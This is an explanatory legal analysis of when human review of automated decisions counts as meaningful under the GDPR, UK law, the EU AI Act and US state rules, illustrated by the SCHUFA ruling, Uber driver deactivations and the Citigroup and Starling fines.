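In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled on a case in which one company calculated a score and another made the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, scores how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. After a lender refused an applicant, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

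The judges disagreed, holding that a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it when it enters into, carries out or ends a contract with the person. They reasoned that the word "decision" is broad enough to include calculating a score. They also wanted to close the gap that SCHUFA's reading would leave. The bureau would escape Article 22 because it had made no decision, and the lender that made the decision could not explain a score it had not calculated.

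The judges also treated Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not the person invokes it, so the bank can be in breach even if the electrician does not object.

In the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice relied on the referring German court's finding that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases. SCHUFA's customers may well have employed people who signed each refusal, but that did not settle whether a human had taken part in the decision.

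High agreement is hard to interpret, however, because it can come from careful reviewers as well as careless ones, as with the Spanish police and VioGén. The judgment contains no percentage at which a lender counts as drawing strongly on a score, and no method for telling a careful lender from a careless one.

It also puts the credit bureau in a difficult position, because whether its score is a regulated decision depends on how its customers use it, which the bureau cannot see. A careful bureau would have to ask them how often they depart from its scores and why. The judges did not decide what happens when a single bank both calculates the score and employs the reviewer, as in the electrician's case. The more direct question in that case is still whether the officer's review was real.

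### Amsterdam: what did the reviewers do?

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered that question on 4 April 2023, in cases that drivers brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola.

Uber closed the accounts of several drivers in Britain and Portugal after its software detected signs of fraud. The company said that employees on a specialist team in Kraków had examined the cases and made the decisions. A lower court accepted this in 2021, but the appeal judges rejected it and described the human involvement as little more than symbolic. The employees had decided from a distance, and the drivers could not give their side first.

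A driver can supply facts that the fraud software lacks, such as the reason for an odd detour. Reviewers who see only what the software flagged have little basis for disagreeing with it. The credit officer has the same problem if she cannot ask the electrician about the unknown account. Even so, Article 22 does not require a hearing before every decision.

In the Ola case, which concerned smaller decisions, the company used fraud-probability scores and profiles of drivers' earnings to help allocate work. The judges held that this too was automated decision-making and that Ola had to explain it to the drivers. No manager had decided to give a particular driver fewer good rides on a particular evening. Article 22 can therefore cover outcomes that nobody at the company thinks of as decisions.

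Uber lost on the accounts largely because it could describe its review procedure but could not show that the review was meaningful in these drivers' cases. Many organisations would struggle to show this if their records contained only a user name, a time and the word "confirmed". After the lost appeal, Article 22 also led to Uber's €825 million fine in 2026.

### Has the EU changed Article 22?

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to digital laws. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would move the article away from being a prohibition with limited exceptions.

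National governments were reluctant too. By March 2026, their draft compromise appeared to have dropped the restructuring, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note dated 17 April, confirms that the next draft kept the prohibition. That draft did loosen the contract exception, so that a company relying on it would no longer have to show that only a fully automated process could have produced the decision.

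The electrician could argue today that automation is not "necessary" for her loan, since a credit officer could decide it. Under the April draft, the fact that an officer could decide it would not alone defeat the bank's case.

EU governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations cannot start until the European Parliament has its own position (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Parliament had none by 25 October. Its members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments (Rijo, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, 2026). The change has therefore not become law, and the original Article 22 still applies.

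The dispute is mainly about when a company may use a solely automated decision, so it would not help a bank that claims its officers reviewed files they never read.

### The United Kingdom since February 2026

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but on 5 February 2026 the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D.

Article 22A, unlike the EU text, defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Article 22B restricts such decisions when they use sensitive data. Article 22C requires organisations to tell people about any solely automated decision with significant effects, whether or not it uses sensitive data, and to let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22D allows ministers to specify by regulation whether a given kind of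 human involvement counts as meaningful.

The ICO, quoted by Inside Privacy, describes the reform as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". A British bank may therefore refuse the electrician's loan without any human review if it offers the safeguards and uses no sensitive data. It can comply by reviewing her application properly or by automating the decision openly. A bank that reviews it only nominally does neither, because the decision is still solely automated and the bank has probably not told her so.

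A benefits office has less freedom. If its software uses claimants' health records, the office needs either their explicit consent or a recognised public-interest condition combined with a contract or legal authority. Whether the office can use the software at all may therefore depend on whether a caseworker's review is real.

Under these rules, human involvement before a decision is separate from human intervention after it. In one of the ICO's examples, a bank's system decides whether to raise a customer's credit limit, and an employee looks at the case only if the customer complains. The complaint procedure may meet a safeguard requirement, but the original decision was still solely automated.

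### The ICO's criteria

The ICO's draft guidance of March 2026 sets out five criteria for the person involved in a decision. That person should assess the decision while their review can still affect the outcome, and be able to influence that outcome. They need the discretion and authority to alter the decision, and enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. They should also consider the relevant data and anything else the decision is based on.

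The credit officer who spends nine seconds on a case may pass most of these tests. She reviews the case before the letter goes out, her employer lets her overturn refusals, and she may be well trained. But she fails the test of considering the relevant data, because she looks only at the score. An organisation that checks only job descriptions and training records could miss this failure.

The first criterion refers to "actual impact on the outcome", but a reviewer can agree with the software if she has examined the case and could have decided otherwise. In one of the ICO's examples, an attendance system flags an employee who is often late, and a manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement, although the manager did what the flag suggested.

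The ICO expects the person to apply the criteria to every decision she makes about someone. Ad hoc spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions have no meaningful human involvement. Whether the law should accept sampling when volumes are very large is a separate dispute.

Designing a system or entering its data does not count as taking part in its decisions. Designers are too remote from any particular case, and an adviser who types a jobseeker's answers into a profiling program has not helped to decide the profile. Organisations should also record how a person was involved, which would be difficult to do for a review that took nine seconds.

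Some automatic outcomes are decisions made by a person rather than by the system. If a shop accepts only certain payment cards, the ICO regards the rejection of another card as the decision of the person who set the rule. A lettings platform that analyses someone's rental history and ratings from past landlords is making its own judgement about that person. Many real systems fall between these examples. A person can write a rule to refuse every applicant under 18, which resembles the card rule, but can also write one to refuse anyone whose income fell by 30%, which requires an evaluation of the applicant's accounts.

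None of this guidance is final. The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on 29 May, and its *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising dated 13 November, still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) explains that a statutory code of practice is due to follow. The definition in Article 22A is already binding, but the five criteria are the regulator's draft reading of it and could change.

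### Employers who did not know

The ICO published a study of recruitment on the same day as the draft. It had spoken to about 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many of those automating recruitment were "likely relying on solely automated decisions". According to Chambers and Partners, employers did not realise that they were making such decisions or know which safeguards they needed.

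Suppose 600 people apply for a job, software ranks them, and a recruiter carefully reads the top 40 applications before choosing whom to interview. The software has rejected each of the other 560 applicants with no human involvement in the decision, even though the recruiter can truthfully say that a person makes every hiring decision.

The study does not measure how common this is. The employers took part voluntarily, as SCL's *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment* (2026) notes, and 30 volunteers cannot represent all British employers. Employers with something to hide may have declined, though those with doubts about their process may have been keener to talk. The finding is also qualified by the word "likely", so it is not a ruling that any of the 30 employers broke the law.

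Even so, it is a reason to distrust surveys that ask organisations to describe their own systems. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of the guidance's costs and benefits, reports that only 1% of UK businesses handling digital personal data said they used automated decision-making in 2024. Among large firms, the figure was 10%. The ICO notes that many organisations call their systems "decision support" instead, and infers that automated decisions are rare because people usually remain involved.

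The recruitment study makes that inference doubtful. Employers who mistake automated decisions for human ones will also report them that way in a survey. The same assessment cites a government survey of organisations that use AI, in which 84% said they check its outputs and 67% said they do so significantly. These answers show that most organisations believe a person is checking, but the survey could not establish whether that person had the time, the file or the authority to change anything.

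### The EU AI Act: designing for oversight

The EU's AI Act regulates the AI system and the organisation around it, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR applies to a decision after it has been made and depends on whether a person contributed to it. The AI Act sets separate duties for the provider that builds the system and the deployer that uses it. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" uses, which include credit scoring, recruitment and eligibility for public benefits.

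Under Article 14, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The people assigned to oversee it must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help them remain aware of automation bias, which Article 14 mentions by name. The required measures depend on the risk, the context and how much the system does by itself.

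Article 26 covers deployers, such as a bank that buys a scoring system. The bank must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and suspend its use if it presents a serious risk. It must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless other laws require something different.

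Neither article generally requires a person to examine every decision. The one exception is for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. No one may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although lawmakers can waive this requirement for police and border authorities where they consider it disproportionate.

The case of the nine-second officer shows that an organisation can comply with the AI Act's staffing rules and still make solely automated decisions under the GDPR. The provider may have done everything Article 14 requires, since the officer could have opened the transactions and overturned the refusal. The bank may have trained her and given her authority, but it could still breach Article 26 if 140 files a day leave her without the necessary "support", which can reasonably be read to include time but does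 not have to be. The GDPR test is whether she used her powers in this case.

Six months of logs may also be too short for a later investigation. Michigan stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and announced the results of its first re-examination in December 2016. If an agency deletes its logs after the minimum period, it may be unable to tell which cases reached a reviewer.

These duties are not yet in force for the systems that matter most here. They were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU amended the Act to delay them. The Council gave its final approval on 29 June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). For stand-alone high-risk systems, such as credit scoring or recruitment software, the new date is 2 December 2027. Until then, a European bank's main legal obligation to involve a person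 comes from Article 22.

### California's definition of human involvement

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22, so what counts as human involvement depends on the state and the industry. California's privacy regulator has written one of the most precise definitions anywhere, in regulations approved in September 2025. The regulations' requirements for automated decisions apply from 1 January 2027.

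The regulations cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in significant decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and healthcare. A business substantially replaces human decision-making when it uses the technology's output to decide without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it together with any other information relevant to the decision, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

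The second condition rules out nominal review almost by definition. A recruiter who looks at a ranking and clicks "reject" has not analysed anything besides the ranking, even if she understands it and could have ignored it.

If she meets all three conditions, the rules don't cover the technology, and the business avoids the duties they impose. Those duties include giving notice before use and, with some exceptions, a chance to opt out. One exception applies when the business lets people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. As in the EU, businesses therefore have a reason to claim that a person was involved, and an applicant who receives no notice may have no reason to question the claim.

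### Doctors and denials

Two American rules on health insurance are stricter, because they prescribe who must make the decision and what that person has to consider.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars state-regulated health insurers from letting software deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may make that decision. The reviewer must review and consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The insurer's software may assist the reviewer, but it may not rely solely on data about groups of patients.

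The patients suing Cigna allege that its doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each denial in 2022, before this law existed. A doctor who did that today in a case of medical necessity would struggle to argue that she had considered the patient's history, because 1.2 seconds is too short to open it. However, the law sets no minimum review time, and a dispute over a two-minute review would be much harder to settle.

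Medicare Advantage plans, such as those UnitedHealth sells, fall under federal rules instead. If a plan expects to deny care as medically unnecessary, a physician or another health professional with appropriate expertise must review the case before the plan issues its decision. Since January 2024, the rules have also required plans to base these decisions on the individual patient's circumstances, including medical history, physicians' recommendations and clinical notes.

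The agency that runs Medicare applied this to software in February 2024. A plan may use an algorithm to help predict how long a patient will need care, but it may not end the care based on that prediction alone. It must also look at the patient's current condition. UnitedHealth says that only physicians can deny coverage, which fits the first part of the rule. Whether this arrangement would meet the second part depends on what those physicians read. The events in Gene Lokken's case began in 2022, before the 2024 requirements.

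Both health rules restrict denials but let an insurer's software approve a claim without a doctor, and patients will rarely object to an approval. Article 22 of the GDPR also covers approvals, since approving a loan is a decision with legal effects. The American approach saves reviewers' time for cases where a mistake is most likely to hurt the patient. It gives less protection when the approval is the problem, for example if the software approves ten days of care and the patient needed twenty.

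### Colorado: influence instead of replacement

Colorado passed the first comprehensive state law on high-risk AI in 2024 and repealed it before it took effect. *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, 2026) attributes the repeal to complaints from industry and the federal government. The old law focused on preventing discrimination and would have imposed broader duties than its replacement, which centres on transparency.

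Governor Jared Polis signed the new law, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) says the law covers automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions about consumers and takes effect on 1 January 2027. A legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay it. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* lists notice, record-keeping and human review among the law's requirements.

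The threshold for applying the rules matters more here than the length of the list. In California, a business can exempt its software from the rules by showing that a person was properly involved. A Colorado business could not do so on an ordinary reading of "materially influence", because a recommendation can influence a careful reviewer as well as a careless one. A Colorado bank would therefore gain little by exaggerating its officers' role, because it would owe applicants the same notice anyway. Much will depend on how courts interpret "materially", since a business might still argue that its reviewers paid so little attention to the software that it made no real difference.

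### Eighty recommendations an hour

Suppose a reviewer handles 80 recommended refusals an hour, one every 45 seconds. She is well trained, can change any recommendation, and reviews each one before it takes effect. Her screen shows a score and a three-line summary. Reading a full file takes five minutes, so she could read at most 12 of the 80, even if she confirmed the rest instantly.

None of these rules sets a minimum time, and 45 seconds can be enough for a simple case, such as checking whether an applicant signed a form. The outcomes below assume that the files contain relevant facts missing from the summary. Each rule is applied to the kind of decision it covers, so the two health rows concern refusals of medical care and the others concern refusals of things such as loans or jobs.

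| Test | Likely result for the reviewer's 80 cases | Status |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | At least 68 are probably solely automated, because she did not consider the relevant data. The company needs an exception and safeguards. | In force; proposed change not adopted |
| SCHUFA | If another company supplied the score and she almost always follows it, calculating the score may itself be the decision. | Judgment of December 2023 |
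| Amsterdam rulings | Her role may be little more than symbolic unless the company can show what she examined. | Judgments of April 2023 |
| UK Articles 22A to 22D, with the ICO's criteria | She fails on relevant data in at least 68 cases. The decisions can still be lawful if the company offers the safeguards and meets the limits on sensitive data. | Law in force; criteria in draft |
| AI Act, Article 14 | The provider may pass, since she can understand and override the output. | From 2 December 2027 |
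| AI Act, Article 26 | The deployer passes on training and authority. Its support for her is doubtful, because she has no time to read the files. | From 2 December 2027 |
| California's automated-decision rules | She has not analysed the other relevant information, so the software counts as replacing human decision-making. | Duties from 1 January 2027 |
| California SB 1120 | The insurer fails, even if she is a physician, wherever she did not consider the patient's history and circumstances. | In force since January 2025 |
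| Medicare Advantage rule | The plan fails if she lacks the right clinical expertise. If she has it, a decision based only on the summary probably still fails. | Individual-patient requirements since January 2024 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Her speed probably makes no difference to whether the law applies, because the recommendations influence the decisions. | From 1 January 2027, unless delayed |

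## Why do regulators punish a missing review even if the decision was right?

Regulators can penalise an organisation when human involvement falls short of the legal tests, even if every decision was correct. The largest example under European privacy law is the €824,990,000 fine that the Dutch data protection authority imposed on Uber in August 2026. British financial supervisors have also punished weak checks, and two of their cases are easier to examine than Uber's because the regulator published detailed findings.

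### Uber's automatic deactivations

Uber's software suspended drivers' accounts when it detected signs of fraud, such as taking a needless detour to raise the fare or accepting trips without intending to complete them. A suspended driver earned nothing through Uber until the suspension ended. The Dutch authority says the software also suspended drivers with low passenger ratings and permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. The incidents took place between 2018 and 2022, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators.

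The case began when 171 French drivers complained to France's privacy regulator, the CNIL, through the human rights organisation Ligue des droits de l'Homme. The CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) dates the complaint to 2020, but PersonalData.IO's *Uber Fined 825 Million Euros by the Dutch Data Protection Authority* (2026), a press release from a Swiss association that helped the drivers retrieve their data, gives 2019. The Dutch authority took over the investigation because Uber's European head office is in Amsterdam.

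In its decision of 17 August 2026, the Dutch regulator found that Uber had broken Article 22 of the GDPR, which prohibits solely automated decisions. The CNIL, which cooperated in the investigation, explains that the deactivations fell under the prohibition because of "the complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process". The regulator also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about its automated decisions. The GDPR requires companies to provide this information even when such decisions are lawful. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) points out that the regulator has not said how much of the fine relates to each finding.

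Neither finding depends on whether the software was right about a particular driver. Some of the suspended drivers had probably inflated their fares, and an employee who reviewed their cases might have suspended them too. Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, objected to the lack of human review itself: "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being."

The GDPR caps such a fine at 4% of a large company's worldwide annual turnover. Uber's turnover in 2025 was about €44.5 billion, so the maximum was about €1.78 billion. The €825 million fine was 1.85% of turnover and 46% of the maximum. Only one GDPR fine has been larger, Ireland's €1.2 billion fine against Meta over data transfers, according to *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* (Gore-Langton, 2026). The Dutch authority had already fined Uber €600,000 in 2018, €10 million in 2023 and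 €290 million in 2024. The 2023 and 2024 fines arose from complaints by the same French drivers but did not concern automated decisions.

### What Uber disputes

Uber has appealed, and the European Data Protection Board reported on 8 October 2026 that no court had yet given a final ruling.

Uber argues that the authority examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago" (ABC News, *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts*, 2026). The authority agrees that the violations have stopped. That may be a reason for a smaller fine, but it does not mean that Uber complied with the law at the time.

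Uber also denies ever automating permanent deactivations, according to Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The authority found that software sometimes made these decisions for drivers with low ratings. The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* adds that Uber told another news site that it "no longer" permanently deactivates accounts by software alone, which is hard to reconcile with its denial. But this is a paraphrase of a company statement, so the difference may come from the reporting. Neither side had published the full decision when the fine became known in August, so outsiders could not check the evidence.

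Uber reportedly responded that temporary suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. A driver who earns €150 a day still loses €450 in a three-day suspension, even if a later review clears him.

Uber calls the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected. It says it deactivated 126 in Europe for low ratings in 2021. The fine equals about €6.5 million for each of them, but this overstates the amount per driver because the 126 covers only one of the five years and excludes fraud suspensions. If Uber deactivated 126 drivers in each of the five years, the fine would be about €1.3 million per driver. The authority has not published the total number of drivers affected.

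The case was also legally simple because the authority found a "complete absence" of human intervention, so it did not have to decide how good a review must be. If an Uber employee had confirmed each suspension within nine seconds, the authority would have faced the harder question of whether a nominal review is enough, as the Amsterdam Court of Appeal did in 2023 for a handful of drivers. In a draft from March 2025, the authority argued that reviewers need real power to overrule the software and must use it when the case calls for it. The Uber fine does not test that position, but the appeal might if Uber produces evidence that employees signed off on the permanent deactivations and the judges have to examine what those employees did.

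### Citigroup: 711 warnings and one click

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London brokerage wanted to sell shares worth $58 million but typed 58 million into the field for index units instead of the field for value. This created a basket of orders worth $444 billion. The trader then checked a field that normally shows the total value, but a data feed was down, so the software multiplied the 58 million units by a default price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000. The trader had expected to see 58 million and carried on.

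A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. Some were "hard" blocks, which no trader could override, and these cancelled orders worth $248 billion. The trader dismissed the rest, which were "soft", with one click and without scrolling down. A last confirmation box showed the remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

Other controls then stopped most of the remaining orders. The trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the rest 14 minutes after placing the order, but by then Citigroup had sold shares worth $1.4 billion. Several European share indices fell sharply for a few minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million. The team that normally monitored such orders was on leave that morning. Its stand-ins did not escalate 284 alerts about unusually large orders, and another team emailed them about the incident 20 minutes after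 the trader had cancelled the order.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the British financial conduct regulator, fined Citigroup £27,766,200. One failing, according to its *Final Notice* (2024), was that Citigroup had not reviewed a pop-up that let traders override warnings without reading them. The FCA put more weight on the lack of a hard block on the total value of a basket. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, and the FCA concluded that the same control in London would have stopped the entire order.

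The pop-up made it easy to review an order in name only. The trader had the authority to cancel and the information needed to do so, but 693 of the warnings were out of sight, and one button dismissed every soft warning. Citigroup could truthfully have said that a person confirmed each order before it went to the market.

Citigroup's order was wrong, so the case does not show a regulator punishing a firm whose decision was right. But the failings lasted much longer than the accident. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the financial soundness of banks, fined Citigroup a further £33,880,000 for failings between April 2018 and May 2022. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) relies on duties such as having effective risk management systems, which a firm can breach even on a day when every order is correct. It is less certain that either regulator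 would have imposed a fine without the accident.

### Starling: 39 names out of 3,088

Banks must not deal with people under financial sanctions. Starling, a British app-based bank, therefore used software to compare customers' names with an official list. A possible match produced an alert, and an employee checked whether the customer was the person on the list.

From July 2017, a wrong setting made the software compare individual customers only with listed people who had British citizenship or residency. That was 39 of 3,088 names, or 1.3%. A customer who matched one of the other 3,049 triggered no alert, so the match bypassed review by an employee.

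Starling found the fault on 30 January 2023, during a review of its sanctions checks. The software had produced no sanctions alerts about individual customers since 1 July 2022. The bank did not regularly track the number of alerts, so nobody had noticed that there had been none for seven months.

The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) on Starling records that the regulator had already told the bank in March 2021 that it was screening customers only against sanctions records for people with known links to the UK. Starling had accepted the risk that this might let a sanctioned person open an account. The bank did not change the setting until almost two years later, after its own review.

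Starling then rescreened all 3.5 million active customers within two weeks, which produced about 48,000 alerts for employees to check. Starling found at least one sanctioned person who had opened an account between December 2019 and November 2023. A separate search of nearly four million past payments took until September 2024 and found several potential sanctions breaches. Almost all customers, though, had rightly been allowed to keep their accounts.

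The FCA fined the bank for the quality of its checks. An office in the Treasury, not the FCA, enforces the sanctions themselves and can act when a bank serves a sanctioned customer. The FCA can act when a bank has no reliable way to find out whether it is serving one.

The fine of £28,959,426 covered more than the screening fault. Starling had also agreed in September 2021 not to open accounts for high-risk customers until its controls improved, and then opened 54,359 such accounts. The FCA took away the £900,000 that the bank had earned from these customers, plus interest. It added a penalty of £40 million, which fell to £28 million because Starling settled early. It is impossible to tell how much the screening fault would have cost by itself.

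### Reasons to penalise the process

Under Article 22, review is one of the conditions for a company to use software to make important decisions. If the bank refuses the electrician without a real review, and none of the exceptions applies, it has automated the decision without permission. That is a breach even if the refusal was right, much as driving without a licence is an offence even if the driver arrives safely.

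This explains why a missing review is a breach, but not why the condition is worth having. Lawmakers can also relax the condition, as Britain did in February 2026.

A better reason is that errors are hard to prove years later. Suppose an Uber driver was suspended in 2018 for taking a detour around a road closed by a burst pipe. An employee who asked him about it that week could have confirmed the closure. By 2026 the driver may not remember the trip, and the regulator would have only the route and the software's output. If regulators had to prove that each suspension was wrong, a company that didn't investigate would be less likely to be penalised than one that kept careful records.

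How much a missing review matters depends on what evidence survives. Starling, a bank, still had its customers' names and the sanctions list, so it could repeat its checks. A regulator could then count the errors and set the fine accordingly. It could not do this for driver suspensions that depended on what the driver would have said at the time.

A rule about process also lets a regulator act before anyone suffers harm. The FCA could in principle have ordered Citigroup to install the missing block in 2014, eight years before the accident. It took a similar step in 2021 when it restricted new high-risk accounts at Starling. But Citigroup paid its fine only after its orders had moved the market, and the Dutch authority fined Uber four years after the last incidents it examined. These cases support the argument for early enforcement only in theory, unless the prospect of a fine led other companies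 to repair their controls in time.

Whether a company repairs its controls depends partly on how much it saves by leaving them broken. Suppose a company makes 100,000 decisions a year, 1% of them are wrong, and each wrong one costs somebody €500, for a total harm of €500,000. Reviewing every decision costs €3 each, or €300,000, and catches 80% of the errors. The review therefore prevents €400,000 of harm, which is more than it costs. But if only one victim in 50 can prove the mistake, the company pays about €10,000 in compensation without the review and €2,000 with it. Skipping the review saves the company €292,000 a year.

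A large enough fine can remove this incentive. If the regulator has a one-in-ten chance of discovering a missing review, the fine has to exceed about €2.9 million for each year without review. However, if reviewers catch only half of the errors, they prevent €250,000 of harm at a cost of €300,000, which makes the requirement difficult to justify on these grounds.

Finally, organisations often tell people that a human will decide, and skipping the review makes that statement false. The surviving claims against Cigna and UnitedHealth rely on such statements, and a customer may have chosen a health plan because of them. But this supports a duty to be honest more than a duty to review, since a company could be honest by announcing that software decides alone.

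Honest notices help people only if they know how they can act on them. PPC Land cites research by the Dutch authority in which nearly two in five residents did not know they had a right to human intervention. An Uber driver would have found the information useful mainly if it came with a quick way to challenge the suspension.

### The objections

Critics can reply that penalties for a missing review reward companies for token reviews. An employee who spent nine seconds on each case could confirm 10,000 suspensions in 25 hours. If regulators punish companies only when no human is involved at all, this work might save a company from a fine of hundreds of millions without helping any driver.

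Nominal review does not meet the legal tests for meaningful involvement. But a regulator has to prove that the reviewer was not really deciding, and the Uber case gives little guidance on how to do that. Until a large fine for nominal review survives an appeal, companies may reasonably suspect that reviewing badly is safer than admitting they have no review.

The Citigroup case offers a better model because the FCA examined whether the check could stop a mistake. Citigroup had warnings, a trader and a confirmation box, but the FCA still found that the pop-up "did not operate effectively as a risk management tool". A privacy regulator could likewise ask for the results of tests that plant errors in the cases under review. If the reviewer missed nearly all of them, the regulator could treat the decisions as unreviewed.

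This would also answer the worry that even sincere reviewers may add little. In the experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, professionals were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as a fair one. If a company's reviewers do the same, forcing it to employ more of them may cost a lot and change few decisions. The penalty should then push the company towards a better check or a better model.

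The complaint that fines are disproportionate depends partly on what a fine is for. Suppose the 126 drivers whom Uber removed in 2021 lost €20,000 each. A fine equal to their losses would be about €2.5 million. Uber brings in that much revenue within half an hour, so the fine would hardly influence how the company designs its systems. The GDPR therefore requires fines to be dissuasive as well as proportionate.

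A missing review can breach the GDPR even if it harmed no one, but that doesn't justify a fine of any particular size. When setting the amount, regulators have to consider how long the breach lasted, how many people it affected, how much damage they suffered and whether the company had broken the rules before. The total number of drivers affected in the Uber case isn't public, so nobody outside the case can judge whether the fine was proportionate.

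The size of a fine also depends on which years' turnover the regulator uses. Sterling reports that the Dutch authority based the fine on Uber's 2025 turnover, three years after the last incidents. Under this method, a fast-growing company pays more if the regulator takes longer. The FCA used Starling's revenue during the breach, about £1.1 billion over four years, and its penalty before the discount was £40 million, or 3.6% of that revenue. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because Uber's is based on one year and Starling's on four.

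Companies have some protection against fines for faults they could not have prevented. In December 2023, in a case about the German housing company Deutsche Wohnen, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a regulator may impose a GDPR fine only if the breach was intentional or negligent. A bank whose supplier secretly changed a routing code might have a defence under this rule, but the defence would be weaker if the bank had never checked whether its decisions matched its reviews.

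The remaining objection is that people lose nothing if a review would have produced the same outcome. Courts often accept this when an individual asks for compensation. *Carey v. Piphus* (1978) concerned pupils whose schools had suspended them without a proper hearing. The US Supreme Court held that if the suspensions were justified, the pupils could recover no more than one dollar unless they proved that the lack of a hearing had itself harmed them. In a 2023 case against the Austrian postal service, the EU Court of Justice similarly held that a GDPR breach alone does not entitle a person to compensation. The person must show actual damage, although it need not be serious.

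This reasoning works less well for a large group. Suppose a bank sends out 2,000 loan refusals without the required review, 5% of them are wrong, and its officers would have caught 80% of the errors. Eighty people went without a loan because of the missing review. But without further evidence, each of the 2,000 has only a 4% chance of being one of the 80. In an ordinary lawsuit, a claimant has to show that the review would more likely than not have changed the outcome, so all 2,000 could lose even though the bank harmed 80 of them. A regulator can penalise the bank without knowing who the 80 are.

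The company claims that the outcomes would have been the same, but it skipped the reviews that would have tested this. It can support the claim by having careful reviewers check a random sample of the decisions now. If they confirm nearly all of them, that is a good argument for a smaller fine. The evidence is weaker for decisions where reviewers would have needed to hear from the affected person at the time.

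### What an organisation can face

A company that discovers a missing review may find alarming figures in the law. For most, the likely consequences are smaller or slower.

| Consequence | Power on paper | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Fine under the GDPR | Up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Uber: €824,990,000, under appeal |
| Fine under the AI Act for failures of human oversight | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | None for high-risk systems, because the duties start on 2 December 2027 |
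| Fine by British financial regulators | No fixed maximum | Citigroup: £61.6 million from two regulators; Starling: £29 million for two breaches |
| Order to stop or change | Regulators can restrict or ban the processing of personal data | A Berlin court upheld an order over automatic credit checks in August 2026 |
| Annulled decisions | Courts and agencies can withdraw them | Michigan withdrew about 44,000 fraud findings |
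| Repayment | The organisation returns money it had no right to take | Robodebt debts in Australia |
| Civil claims | Compensation for proven damage, or for broken promises | Cigna and UnitedHealth in court; a claim against Uber in preparation |
| Reporting | Depends on the industry and the type of failure | Starling's notifications to the FCA |

In the two European rows, the percentage sets the maximum fine once a company's turnover passes €500 million. A smaller lender with a turnover of €100 million could in theory pay €20 million under the GDPR, a fifth of its annual revenue. Under the AI Act, the limit for small companies is the lower of the two figures. The Act's better-known maximum of 7% applies to prohibited uses of AI, not to a bank's failure to review its credit decisions.

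Fines of this size are rare. PPC Land cites European statistics showing that the Dutch authority imposed fines in 0.03% of its cases between 2018 and 2023. The Uber fine equals 72% of the total of about €1.15 billion in fines that privacy regulators across the European Economic Area issued in 2025.

By May 2026, courts had annulled, or companies were challenging, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced. That share includes pending cases, so it is a poor measure of how often companies win. A court in Rome annulled a €15 million fine against OpenAI, and one in Luxembourg sent Amazon's €746 million fine back to the regulator. Uber is still fighting its Dutch fines from 2023 and 2024.

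Both the GDPR and the AI Act let each EU country decide whether regulators can fine public bodies. A benefits office may therefore face no fine for unreviewed decisions, in which case claimants depend on the courts or on an order from the regulator.

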